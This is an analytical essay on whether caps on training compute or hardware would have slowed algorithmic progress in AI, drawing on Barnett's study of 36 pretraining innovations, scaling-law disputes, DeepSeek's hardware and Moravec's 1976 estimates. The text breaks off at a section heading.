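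Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text. All of them went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, directly or through earlier models in the same families. Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail.

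Barnett read the original paper for each innovation and, where it gave enough information, estimated the total FLOP for all the models the researchers trained, including versions with parts removed, and the combined peak FLOP/s of the hardware they used.

| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Peak hardware (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into common pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
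| Transformer, the design behind most current language models | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, which saves memory when many GPUs train one model | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | not known |
| DeepSeekMoE, which uses only part of the network at a time | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | not known |

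The Transformer's designers used one machine with eight GPUs. Their experiments took about 60 times as many FLOP as one AlexNet training run, still few by later standards. Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, used almost no FLOP. Most of these do the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers could test them with a few training steps, though many of the tests needed a large cluster.

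For innovations that needed training runs, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold a year. FLOP/s per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of developing an innovation roughly doubled each year.

### What a cap would have allowed

A compute cap can limit total FLOP or the hardware a researcher may use. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and about half under a cap of eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically. The finding was inconvenient for Barnett, who thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed in AI development for safety.

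The share that fits depends heavily on the period. The table applies a cap of 10^21 FLOP to Barnett's figures.

| Years | Innovations | Within 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 12 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Of the 36 innovations, 18 fit within the cap, but a laboratory under this cap in 2024 could not have repeated any of that year's innovations at the published scale. Barnett expects a typical innovation that needs training runs to take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, so a cap that was generous in 2017 would become very tight.

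Applying both caps leaves only 10 to 12 innovations. The count is a range because one method is almost exactly at the hardware limit and another has no hardware figure. However, most of the innovations that the hardware cap removes are ways of training on many GPUs at once, which a laboratory with eight GPUs would have little use for.

The hardware result is less certain than the FLOP result, because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure. Twelve of those 13 used more than 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the biggest projects are mostly missing from the hardware count, and the estimated share that fits under the hardware cap is probably too high.

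A laboratory with little hardware can also run it for longer. Eight H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak perform 10^21 FLOP in under four days and 10^23 in about a year. At that rate, they could have done the computation for 20 of the 27 innovations that needed training runs within a year each, although some of the models would not have fitted in their memory. Barnett suggests that a FLOP cap could reset every month. Under a cap of 10^21 FLOP a month, a project that needs 10^22 would take ten months, and one that needs 10^23 would take more than eight years.

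### What published papers leave out

Papers usually report the experiments that support their conclusions and leave out failed ones, so Barnett's totals are too low and too many innovations appear to fit within the cap. *IADR* (2026), a paper on simulating moving surfaces with neural networks, is unusual in reporting compute for the whole project. Its listed training runs took about 284 GPU-hours, but the whole project took more than 2,900.

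The most detailed evidence comes from Moshi, a speech model built by the French laboratory Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of 3,534 training runs and broke down the compute they used.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Designing and tuning the models | 71% |
| Debugging and failed runs | almost 14% |
| Tests for the published paper, and safety analyses | 11% |
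| Training the final models | under 4% |

The ratio of development compute to final training compute depended on how new the work was. Development of Moshi's fairly standard language model took about 6.5 times the compute of its final training run, compared with about 40 times for the novel main model. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs also accounted for a minority of research compute spending at companies: 9.6 per cent at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap between them would be smaller if measured in FLOP.

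These ratios have a limited effect on Barnett's result. If every innovation had taken ten times the published FLOP, a cap of 10^21 would have allowed 14 of them instead of 18. At 40 times, it would have allowed 12. The count falls slowly because the published totals range from 2 × 10^18 to almost 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the nine innovations that used almost no compute still fit.

Leaving out earlier work also understates the effect of a cap. Most of the innovations on the list modify or speed up the Transformer, so a cap that prevented the Transformer would have prevented them too, however little compute they needed.

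Leaving out later tests at scale also understates the compute an innovation needs. A company may not trust a method that has worked only in small models. For example, the experiments that introduced "fill-in-the-middle" training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek then used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to check the method.

Adaptation has the opposite effect, because researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and choose ideas that needed less compute to test. The savings from random search suggest how much compute people can save when they try. So although Barnett's totals are minimum figures for the compute researchers used, they may have needed less than that, and nobody has measured the difference.

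### Counting innovations and weighing them

Counting innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as a small improvement in how a model splits up words. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated that, at 2023 levels of compute, replacing an older kind of network with the Transformer cut the compute needed about 350-fold, and better balancing of model size and data cut it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, those two changes made up 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could account for.

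A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed the Transformer paper, which accounts for 72 per cent of those gains, but not the Chinchilla paper, which accounts for 16 per cent. This cap looks milder when papers are weighted by value than it does in Barnett's count. A cap of 10^19 FLOP reduces the count only from 18 to 11, but it removes most of the value because it excludes the Transformer paper. The weighted result therefore depends mainly on whether the cap allows that paper.

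Even that weighting is too favourable to the cap, because the Transformer saves much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A laboratory under a cap could have invented it but gained only a small part of the benefit.

### Advances that depend on compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations by whether their benefit depends on scale. Compute-independent advances improve efficiency by a similar factor at any scale, while compute-dependent advances bring most of their benefit in large models and have little effect on small ones, or even make them worse.

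The group estimated from published results that the Transformer, which it classed as compute-dependent, had a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50. It estimated gains of about 1.7 each for two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which represent word order.

The group then tested several methods in small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights, training each model for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the standard model took to reach a given error by the number the modified model took, so a figure above 1 means the method saved compute. When a modified model never matched the standard model's final error, they compared the two at the modified model's best error instead.

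| Method | Group's classification | Gain in smaller model | Gain in larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

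Attention is the part of a Transformer that compares each piece of text with others. Sparse attention skips some of those comparisons, and multi-query attention shares some of the stored values to save memory. FlashAttention performs the same arithmetic with fewer memory transfers, so it had almost no effect on the number of steps but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

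The experiments show that some methods help even in very small models, but they support the classification only weakly. The gains that were supposed to be independent of compute shrank in the larger model, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The figures for the two compute-dependent methods are also inconsistent. At the larger size, both methods had lower error than the standard model, so their gains should be at least 1 by the group's own definition. The experiments covered only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so the trend could change at larger scales.

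The classification also describes the amount of compute at which an advance is useful, not the amount its inventors needed. The Transformer is compute-dependent, yet its designers developed it on eight GPUs. Sanderson's group concludes that hardware restrictions would slow progress but not stop it. The group adds that a laboratory with a lot of compute has an advantage even at finding compute-independent advances, because it can test more ideas.

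### DeepSeek's restricted hardware

DeepSeek is a popular example of what researchers can do with limited hardware, because American export controls restrict its access to Nvidia's best chips. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. DeepSeek also used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

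That is an elevenfold reduction in GPU-hours, but DeepSeek still used far more hardware than the caps in Barnett's study would allow. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak FLOP/s as H100s. That is 256 times the eight-GPU cap, and training V3 on eight of these cards would have taken about 40 years.

The 2.8 million hours also exclude much of the research behind the model. DeepSeek's methods reduced the compute needed for training, but Barnett's figures for developing three of the methods used in V3 range from 1.2 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP each, more than 100 times the 10^21 cap.

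Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much hardware it had in total. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the company acknowledged having 10,000 A100 GPUs, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 newer ones. The Decoder covered a report that DeepSeek had also used thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the secret data centres the report described.

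More recent figures come from a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, of a meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, report that Liang spoke of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. They find this ratio reasonable for running finished models, but estimate that Nvidia's chip is eight to ten times as fast in training, which would make the 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips.

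It is also unclear whether DeepSeek has trained a leading model without Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei chips, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find no proof that it used them for pretraining. A clearer test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei hardware (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

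In the transcript published by The Low Down, Liang says that exploratory research needs very few chips and depends mainly on ideas. Yet Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang puts China 6 to 18 months behind the United States, mainly for lack of computing power. Both statements can be true if exploring an idea takes few chips but turning it into a leading model takes many more.

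DeepSeek could also learn from what other companies had tried. But Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying doesn't remove the need for research compute. DeepSeek's record shows that a skilled group can do well with thousands of second-best chips, but not that it could have done so with eight.

### Applying the method to 2009–2012

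Barnett's caps would not have restricted the early boom. 10^21 FLOP is enough for about 1,500 AlexNet runs, and eight H100s could do the arithmetic for one run in under four minutes. A more useful limit for those years is the speed of the hardware researchers would have had without cheap graphics cards and games consoles. The last two columns show how long the same work would have taken on CPUs, at a fifth of the speed with a well-written program and at a fortieth with a weaker one.

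| Work | Hardware | Days taken | Days at a fifth of the speed | Days at a fortieth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina's largest layer, with ten million examples, 2009 | one GTX 280 | 0.2 | 1 | 8 |
| Pinto's search of 7,500 vision models, 2009 | 23 PlayStation 3 consoles | 7 | 35 | 280 |
| IDSIA's best digit network, 2010 | one GTX 280 | 5 | 24 | 190 |
| Hinton's ImageNet network with dropout, 2012 | one GTX 580 | 4 | 20 | 160 |
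| AlexNet, one network, 2012 | two GTX 580s | 5–6 | 28 | 220 |

If a researcher was willing to wait 100 days for a result, all five would have been possible at a fifth of the speed, but only Raina's would have been possible at a fortieth of the speed. Google's face detector, which trained on ordinary processors, would have been possible either way.

Like Barnett's list, the table mostly gives times for the reported run, not the whole project. Krizhevsky spent a year retraining AlexNet, about 66 times as long as a single run took. The ratio for the novel part of Moshi was lower, at 40. At a fifth of the speed, Krizhevsky's experiments would have taken five years. A single AlexNet run fits easily within the limit, but the project fits only if he could have found a good design with far fewer trials.

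### Ideas that nobody tried

A list of successes leaves out useful ideas that researchers never tested because they lacked the compute. Suppose there are 100 useful ideas, of which half need little compute to test and half need a lot. Researchers test all of the first half but have enough compute for only ten of the second, so the list of successes has 60 entries. A cap that allows only the low-compute tests would preserve 50 of those 60 successes, or 83 per cent, but only half of all the useful ideas.

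This problem seems to affect Barnett's figures. Of the 15 listed innovations from before 2022, 12 (80 per cent) fit within 10^21 FLOP. With the next three years included, the share falls to 50 per cent. Part of the drop probably came from laboratories running larger experiments simply because they could, but larger budgets also let them test ideas they could not have tested before.

Work on neural networks before the boom has similar gaps. In 1989, LeCun's group did not even consider a network as complex as LeNet-5, so a list of that year's innovations would not show that slow computers had ruled out such a network.

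The missing ideas could also make a cap look worse than it is. When compute is plentiful, researchers may overlook methods that would be worth finding only if it were scarce, so the list would omit those methods too. Barnett proposes interviewing researchers about their failed experiments. Interviewers could also ask which projects they wanted to try but lacked the resources for, although people can't report ideas that never occurred to them.

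## What small experiments miss about large models

Researchers can also miss a useful idea by testing it on too small a scale. In 2009, Pinto and colleagues reported a search through thousands of vision models. They wrote that if a model fell short of biological vision, they could not tell whether its ideas were wrong, its parts were badly combined, or it was too small. Trying thousands of combinations addressed the second possibility but not the third, since each model had only about half an hour on a games console. In a talk on its GTX 280 experiments, Raina's group similarly warned that people may confuse the effect of a model with the effect of its scale.

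A small experiment can give a false negative, where a method does badly but would do well in a large test, or a false positive, where a method does well but loses its advantage in a large one. Karpathy's copy of the 1989 digit network gave a false negative for ReLUs, which brought no substantial gain there but made AlexNet practical. Pre-training in speech recognition was closer to a false positive, since networks with plenty of labelled speech did not need it.

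Small experiments can wrongly rule out a method that would work in a large model. This mistake may go unnoticed for years, because few people will try a method in a large training run after it has failed a small test. The opposite mistake can waste a large run, but researchers discover it from the results.

### Two error curves that cross

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Researchers usually measure its error, or loss, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. As training compute C grows, the loss tends to follow a power law:

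L = E + A × C^(−α).

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast it falls.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to Transformers and to LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. They set E at 1.9 and found

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

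LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

The LSTM's curve starts lower but falls more slowly. The two curves cross where C^0.026 = 86.2/39.7 = 2.17, which gives C ≈ 9 × 10^12 FLOP, and the Transformer has the lower loss above that point.

The compute-equivalent gain depends on where one measures it, so Gundlach's group treats it as a function, f(C). If the old method uses C FLOP, the new one matches it with C/f(C). Setting the two fitted curves equal gives

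f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,170,

with 0.2796 as the more exact exponent. The table shows what the curves predict.

| FLOP | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 8.13 | 8.50 | 0.54 |
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7.1 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.09 | 93 |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 |

A gain of 0.54 means the Transformer needs almost twice as much compute as the LSTM. LeNet-5 took about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP to train, so if these curves hold at that scale, a researcher with that much compute would have rejected the Transformer. But the group fitted the curves only to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, more than a thousand times the crossing point. The example is therefore an extrapolation that shows how a false negative could arise, not an observed case.

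The difference in loss is also misleading because it hides how much the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP, the difference stays close to 0.6 while the compute-equivalent gain rises 48-fold. Each further reduction in loss takes much more compute than the one before, so closing the same gap takes a larger multiple of compute at larger scales.

### Why small tests explain so little progress

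Gundlach's group tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The group changed parts of a small Transformer one at a time, including its activation function, normalisation and optimiser (the rule that turns error signals into weight changes), and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, improved it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

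Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time raised the total to about 76. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Scale could account for most of the gap between the small experiments and the original estimate. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves to the compute typical of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of 77. Using the gains at 2023 levels of compute, the group could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, within a factor of 6.5 of the original estimate.

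These experiments were also small. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, so the largest was half the size of AlexNet, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The 77-fold figure is therefore an extrapolation, and the figures for 2023 rest on a much longer one. When the group varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the 3,360-fold total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

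The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the Transformer, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach's group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings at each size could narrow the gap, so the exact multiple is doubtful. But the growth from 7.9 to 29 doesn't depend on extending the curves to 2017 or 2023.

The benefit of most other improvements changed much less with scale. The group fitted an exponent of 0.093 for its modern Transformer and 0.089 for one with older components. On those fits, a millionfold increase in compute raises the value of the newer components only 1.8-fold, compared with 48-fold for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Changing the optimiser also hardly affected the exponent. Researchers relying on small experiments would have estimated the value of these improvements roughly correctly, but badly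 underestimated the most important one, the switch to Transformers.

The relative contributions of better methods and better hardware also depend on scale. For someone limited to 10^16 FLOP, a sixty-fifth of an AlexNet run, the group estimates that language-modelling methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, compared with its estimate of a 32-fold gain from hardware over ten years. A researcher with little compute may therefore have benefited more from cheaper chips than from methods other people discovered, while the largest laboratories benefited far more from new methods.

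### How small models misled the first scaling law

Fitting a curve to many small runs is safer than relying on one, but the curve can still be wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, partly to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, so when C is fixed, a larger model has to learn from less text. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27.

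Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion weights. They found that model size and the amount of data should both grow as about C^0.5. For a large run, the two laws imply very different model sizes and amounts of data.

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: model size | Hoffmann: data |
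|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold |

Developers had been making models larger without giving them much more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was also trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's group then used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

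Part of the mistake was in counting. Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token, because this made the results for different depths line up better. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, approximate the total number of weights as

N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N is the number without embeddings. A model with a million other weights has about 4.7 million in its embeddings, or 83 per cent of the total. With a billion other weights, the share is below 5 per cent. Leaving out embeddings therefore distorts the results for small models much more than for large ones. When Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula for the loss, restricted it to the sizes Kaplan's group had used and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

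In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result in experiments, then corrected the method one feature at a time.

| Version, each including the corrections above it unless noted | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Counts the arithmetic of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortens the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
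| Fits the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tunes the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

Warm-up is the opening period of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's group gave every model a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. For some small models, this was longer than the best complete training run. Those models needed extra tokens to get past the warm-up, so small models seemed to need more data than they did. The batch size had a similar effect. With about half a million tokens in each step, the small models finished training after only a few hundred steps.

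Hoffmann's group attributed much of the disagreement to how the learning rate falls during training, but Porian's results suggest that this mattered little. Pearce and Song attribute more of the disagreement to embeddings than Porian does, but in both of these later studies the errors in method had the largest effect in the smallest models.

Kaplan's group could not have discovered the mistake by checking how well the curve fitted, because Porian's reproduction of the wrong law explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the best model size. The wrong split also wasted hardly any compute at small scale, so testing both splits at 10^19 FLOP would have given no reason to prefer either. Gundlach's group derived a formula showing that better balancing would have cut the compute by a factor of about 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.9 at 10^21 and 7.3 at 10^23.

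Even so, small models could have given the right answer. Porian's models had only 5 million to 901 million weights, and the largest budget in the analysis was about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of Chinchilla's. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million weights, an experiment that a student could have run on one graphics card. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the weights and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

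Both groups, however, knew which answer to look for. In 2020 nobody had a reason to suspect the warm-up or the embeddings, and only Hoffmann's much larger study showed that something was wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other researchers have since confirmed that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, although one group found that higher-quality text favours fewer tokens per weight. Hoffmann's group also saw a slight curve in its results where a power law predicts a straight line, so its law may be inaccurate at still larger scales.

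### An optimiser from low-cost contests

Muon is a well-known case of a method that researchers developed cheaply and large companies then adopted. It is an optimiser, and it competes with AdamW, the standard choice for language models. While AdamW handles each weight separately, Muon treats all the changes to a layer as one matrix, M, and splits it into directions and strengths:

M = U Σ Vᵀ.

U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. If the gradient has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, both become 1, so the network also learns from the weaker signal. The approximation takes only a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well.

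The Muon optimiser came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time (*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, 2025). In small experiments reported in *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), it sped up the record for matching the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35 and helped train a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute. On CIFAR-10, it cut the time to reach 94 per cent accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 GPU.

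Speed contests make small experiments more trustworthy in one respect, because each entrant has to beat a record that others have tried hard to improve. Ordinary papers often compare against a weaker baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, took an AdamW recipe that many papers had used as a baseline and changed only the learning rate. A model with 100 million weights then trained twice as fast. Several papers had claimed twofold gains for new optimisers over such baselines, so poor tuning of the baselines may explain much of those gains.

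Wen's group tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately and compared them on models of four sizes. Muon's advantage shrank from 1.4-fold in models with 0.1 billion weights to 1.1-fold in those with 1.2 billion. Muon did best when models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, but two related optimisers, Kron and SOAP, did better at 160 or more. Rankings sometimes changed near the end of training, as the learning rate fell, so a researcher who stopped runs early to save compute could have picked the wrong optimiser.

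A 1.1-fold gain in compute efficiency, which cuts the compute needed by about a tenth, is also hard to detect. On the Transformer curve fitted by Gundlach's group, such a gain at 10^18 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.016, from 3.73. Random variation between runs or a slightly better learning rate could hide a difference that small.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a clearer example of a false positive. Optimisers that use only the sign of each change, up or down, could beat AdamW on small models when the batches were large enough, but the advantage disappeared in a model with 720 million weights. The study also ranked Muon lower than Wen's group did. Wen and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the two groups had different hardware, which led them to test different batch sizes. The other researchers mostly used one to eight GPUs, on which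 small batches make sense, while Wen's group had 128 of Google's TPU chips, which need large batches to run efficiently.

Other results conflict on whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. *Muon* (2025), a separate paper on combining the optimiser with newer network designs, reports that Muon needed about half as many FLOP as AdamW and that this reduction grew slightly with model size. But that gain is larger than any Wen's group found against a well-tuned AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens in tests on models of up to 4 billion weights. That is a 1.11- to 1.18-fold gain, about the same as Wen's group found at 1.2 billion weights.

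In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW in models with up to 72 billion weights, 8 billion of which are active for any one token, trained on trillions of tokens. If Muon's lead over AdamW had kept shrinking at the rate Wen's group measured, Muon would have fallen behind at about 2.5 billion weights. By 2026, developers had used Muon to train leading Chinese models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

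The low-cost contests identified a good method, but they could not show how much it would help on thousands of GPUs or what problems might arise there. In the large tests, Khona's group found that Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Larger batches let a developer divide each training step among more GPUs, so at this scale the better optimisers save time as well as compute. However, SOAP became unstable with very large batches, and its loss jumped during training until the group modified it.

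### Whether data or models improved more

Small experiments can also distort our picture of what has driven progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP, about 15 times AlexNet's training compute, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better models. The two gains were mostly independent, so a newer dataset helped old and new recipes by similar amounts.

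Patel and Han doubt that this ranking holds for the largest models. Many improvements made larger training runs possible by keeping training stable or saving memory. A run of 10^19 FLOP has few of these problems, so tests at that scale understate the value of such improvements. Filtering out poor text may also matter more for a small model, which has limited capacity. A large model can learn more, and filtering too strictly means training it on the same text many times.

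The test could also underrate the value of newer datasets' size. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion, so the old dataset was large enough. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens, more than 150 times what the old dataset contains. The size of newer datasets matters at that scale, but a small run can't show this. Small runs probably also exaggerate the value of careful filtering, so the 12-fold figure could be too high or too low.

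The comparison also starts with the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. It therefore leaves out the switch from LSTMs that dominates the results of Gundlach's group. The two studies cover different changes and don't contradict each other.

### How often companies measure progress

An old method is a poor baseline when newer methods gain more from scale. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach's group calculates that the models' measured efficiency would rise 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, even if nobody invented anything new. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same models would have a constant twofold advantage and so show no progress.

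This matters for forecasts of how fast AI could improve if AI systems took over research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Some forecasters estimate future progress from past gains in efficiency. If those gains came partly from growing compute, future gains would be smaller with a fixed supply. Davidson (2026) accepts this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one rather than with a method from years before.

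Davidson illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

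The LSTM and Transformer curves suggest that frequent comparisons reduce the error. Tripling the compute multiplies the Transformer's gain by only 1.4, whereas a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 6.9. A company that compares its methods every few months, between modest increases in compute, should therefore overestimate progress only slightly. But Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the figures needed to check.

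Frequent comparisons don't help a researcher who can't train large models. A company that has just tripled its compute can test promising ideas again at the new scale, and may find that some that failed before now work. A group limited to 10^19 FLOP can compare several small sizes and check whether a method's advantage grows with size, as Gundlach's group did with the Transformer. But these comparisons won't show a growing advantage if the method is worse at every size the group can train and becomes better only at larger ones.

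## How limited machines shaped estimates of the compute intelligence needs

Limited hardware can distort people's view of a whole field as well as single methods. If no program on the available machines sees or reasons as well as a person, researchers may conclude either that the machines are too weak or that nobody has found the right program. Hans Moravec and John McCarthy argued about this at Stanford University in 1976. Moravec, a student working on robot vision, thought computers were about a million times too slow. McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought they were probably fast enough already.

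### Moravec's case for more power

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the brain with the PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories. He started with vision, assuming that the visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to each image and handles ten images of a million points every second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to one image, so it was 1,000 × 10 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then cut this factor to 100,000 because a computer might not need to apply every operation everywhere.

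He also made an estimate based on the number of nerve cells. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off every thousandth of a second, the nervous system can produce 40 trillion bits of change per second. He put the PDP-10 at no more than 10 million bits per second, which is about 4 million times less, though he described the gap as roughly a million. By his estimate, sharing the computer cut each user's power tenfold, and a convenient programming language could reduce it by another factor of 10 to 100.

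Moravec thought this shortage distorted research because people spent their time looking for shortcuts that needed little computing, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". With faster machines, they could try several schemes that needed a lot of computing and compare the results. He compared this to flight, which is very hard with a weak engine, but with enough power "a shingle will fly". Designers could refine the aerodynamics once crude aeroplanes were flying. He also argued from evolution that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, because octopuses and squid had developed large brains independently of vertebrates.

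He expected the shortage to end soon. A million dollars would buy about 1,000 small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and he predicted that computing would become 1,000 times cheaper in ten years. At that rate, a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain by 1986.

That forecast was far too optimistic. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that a typical mid-1980s workstation cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), roughly the speed of a PDP-10. At that price, a million dollars bought the equivalent of 100 PDP-10s, not a million.

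### McCarthy's reply

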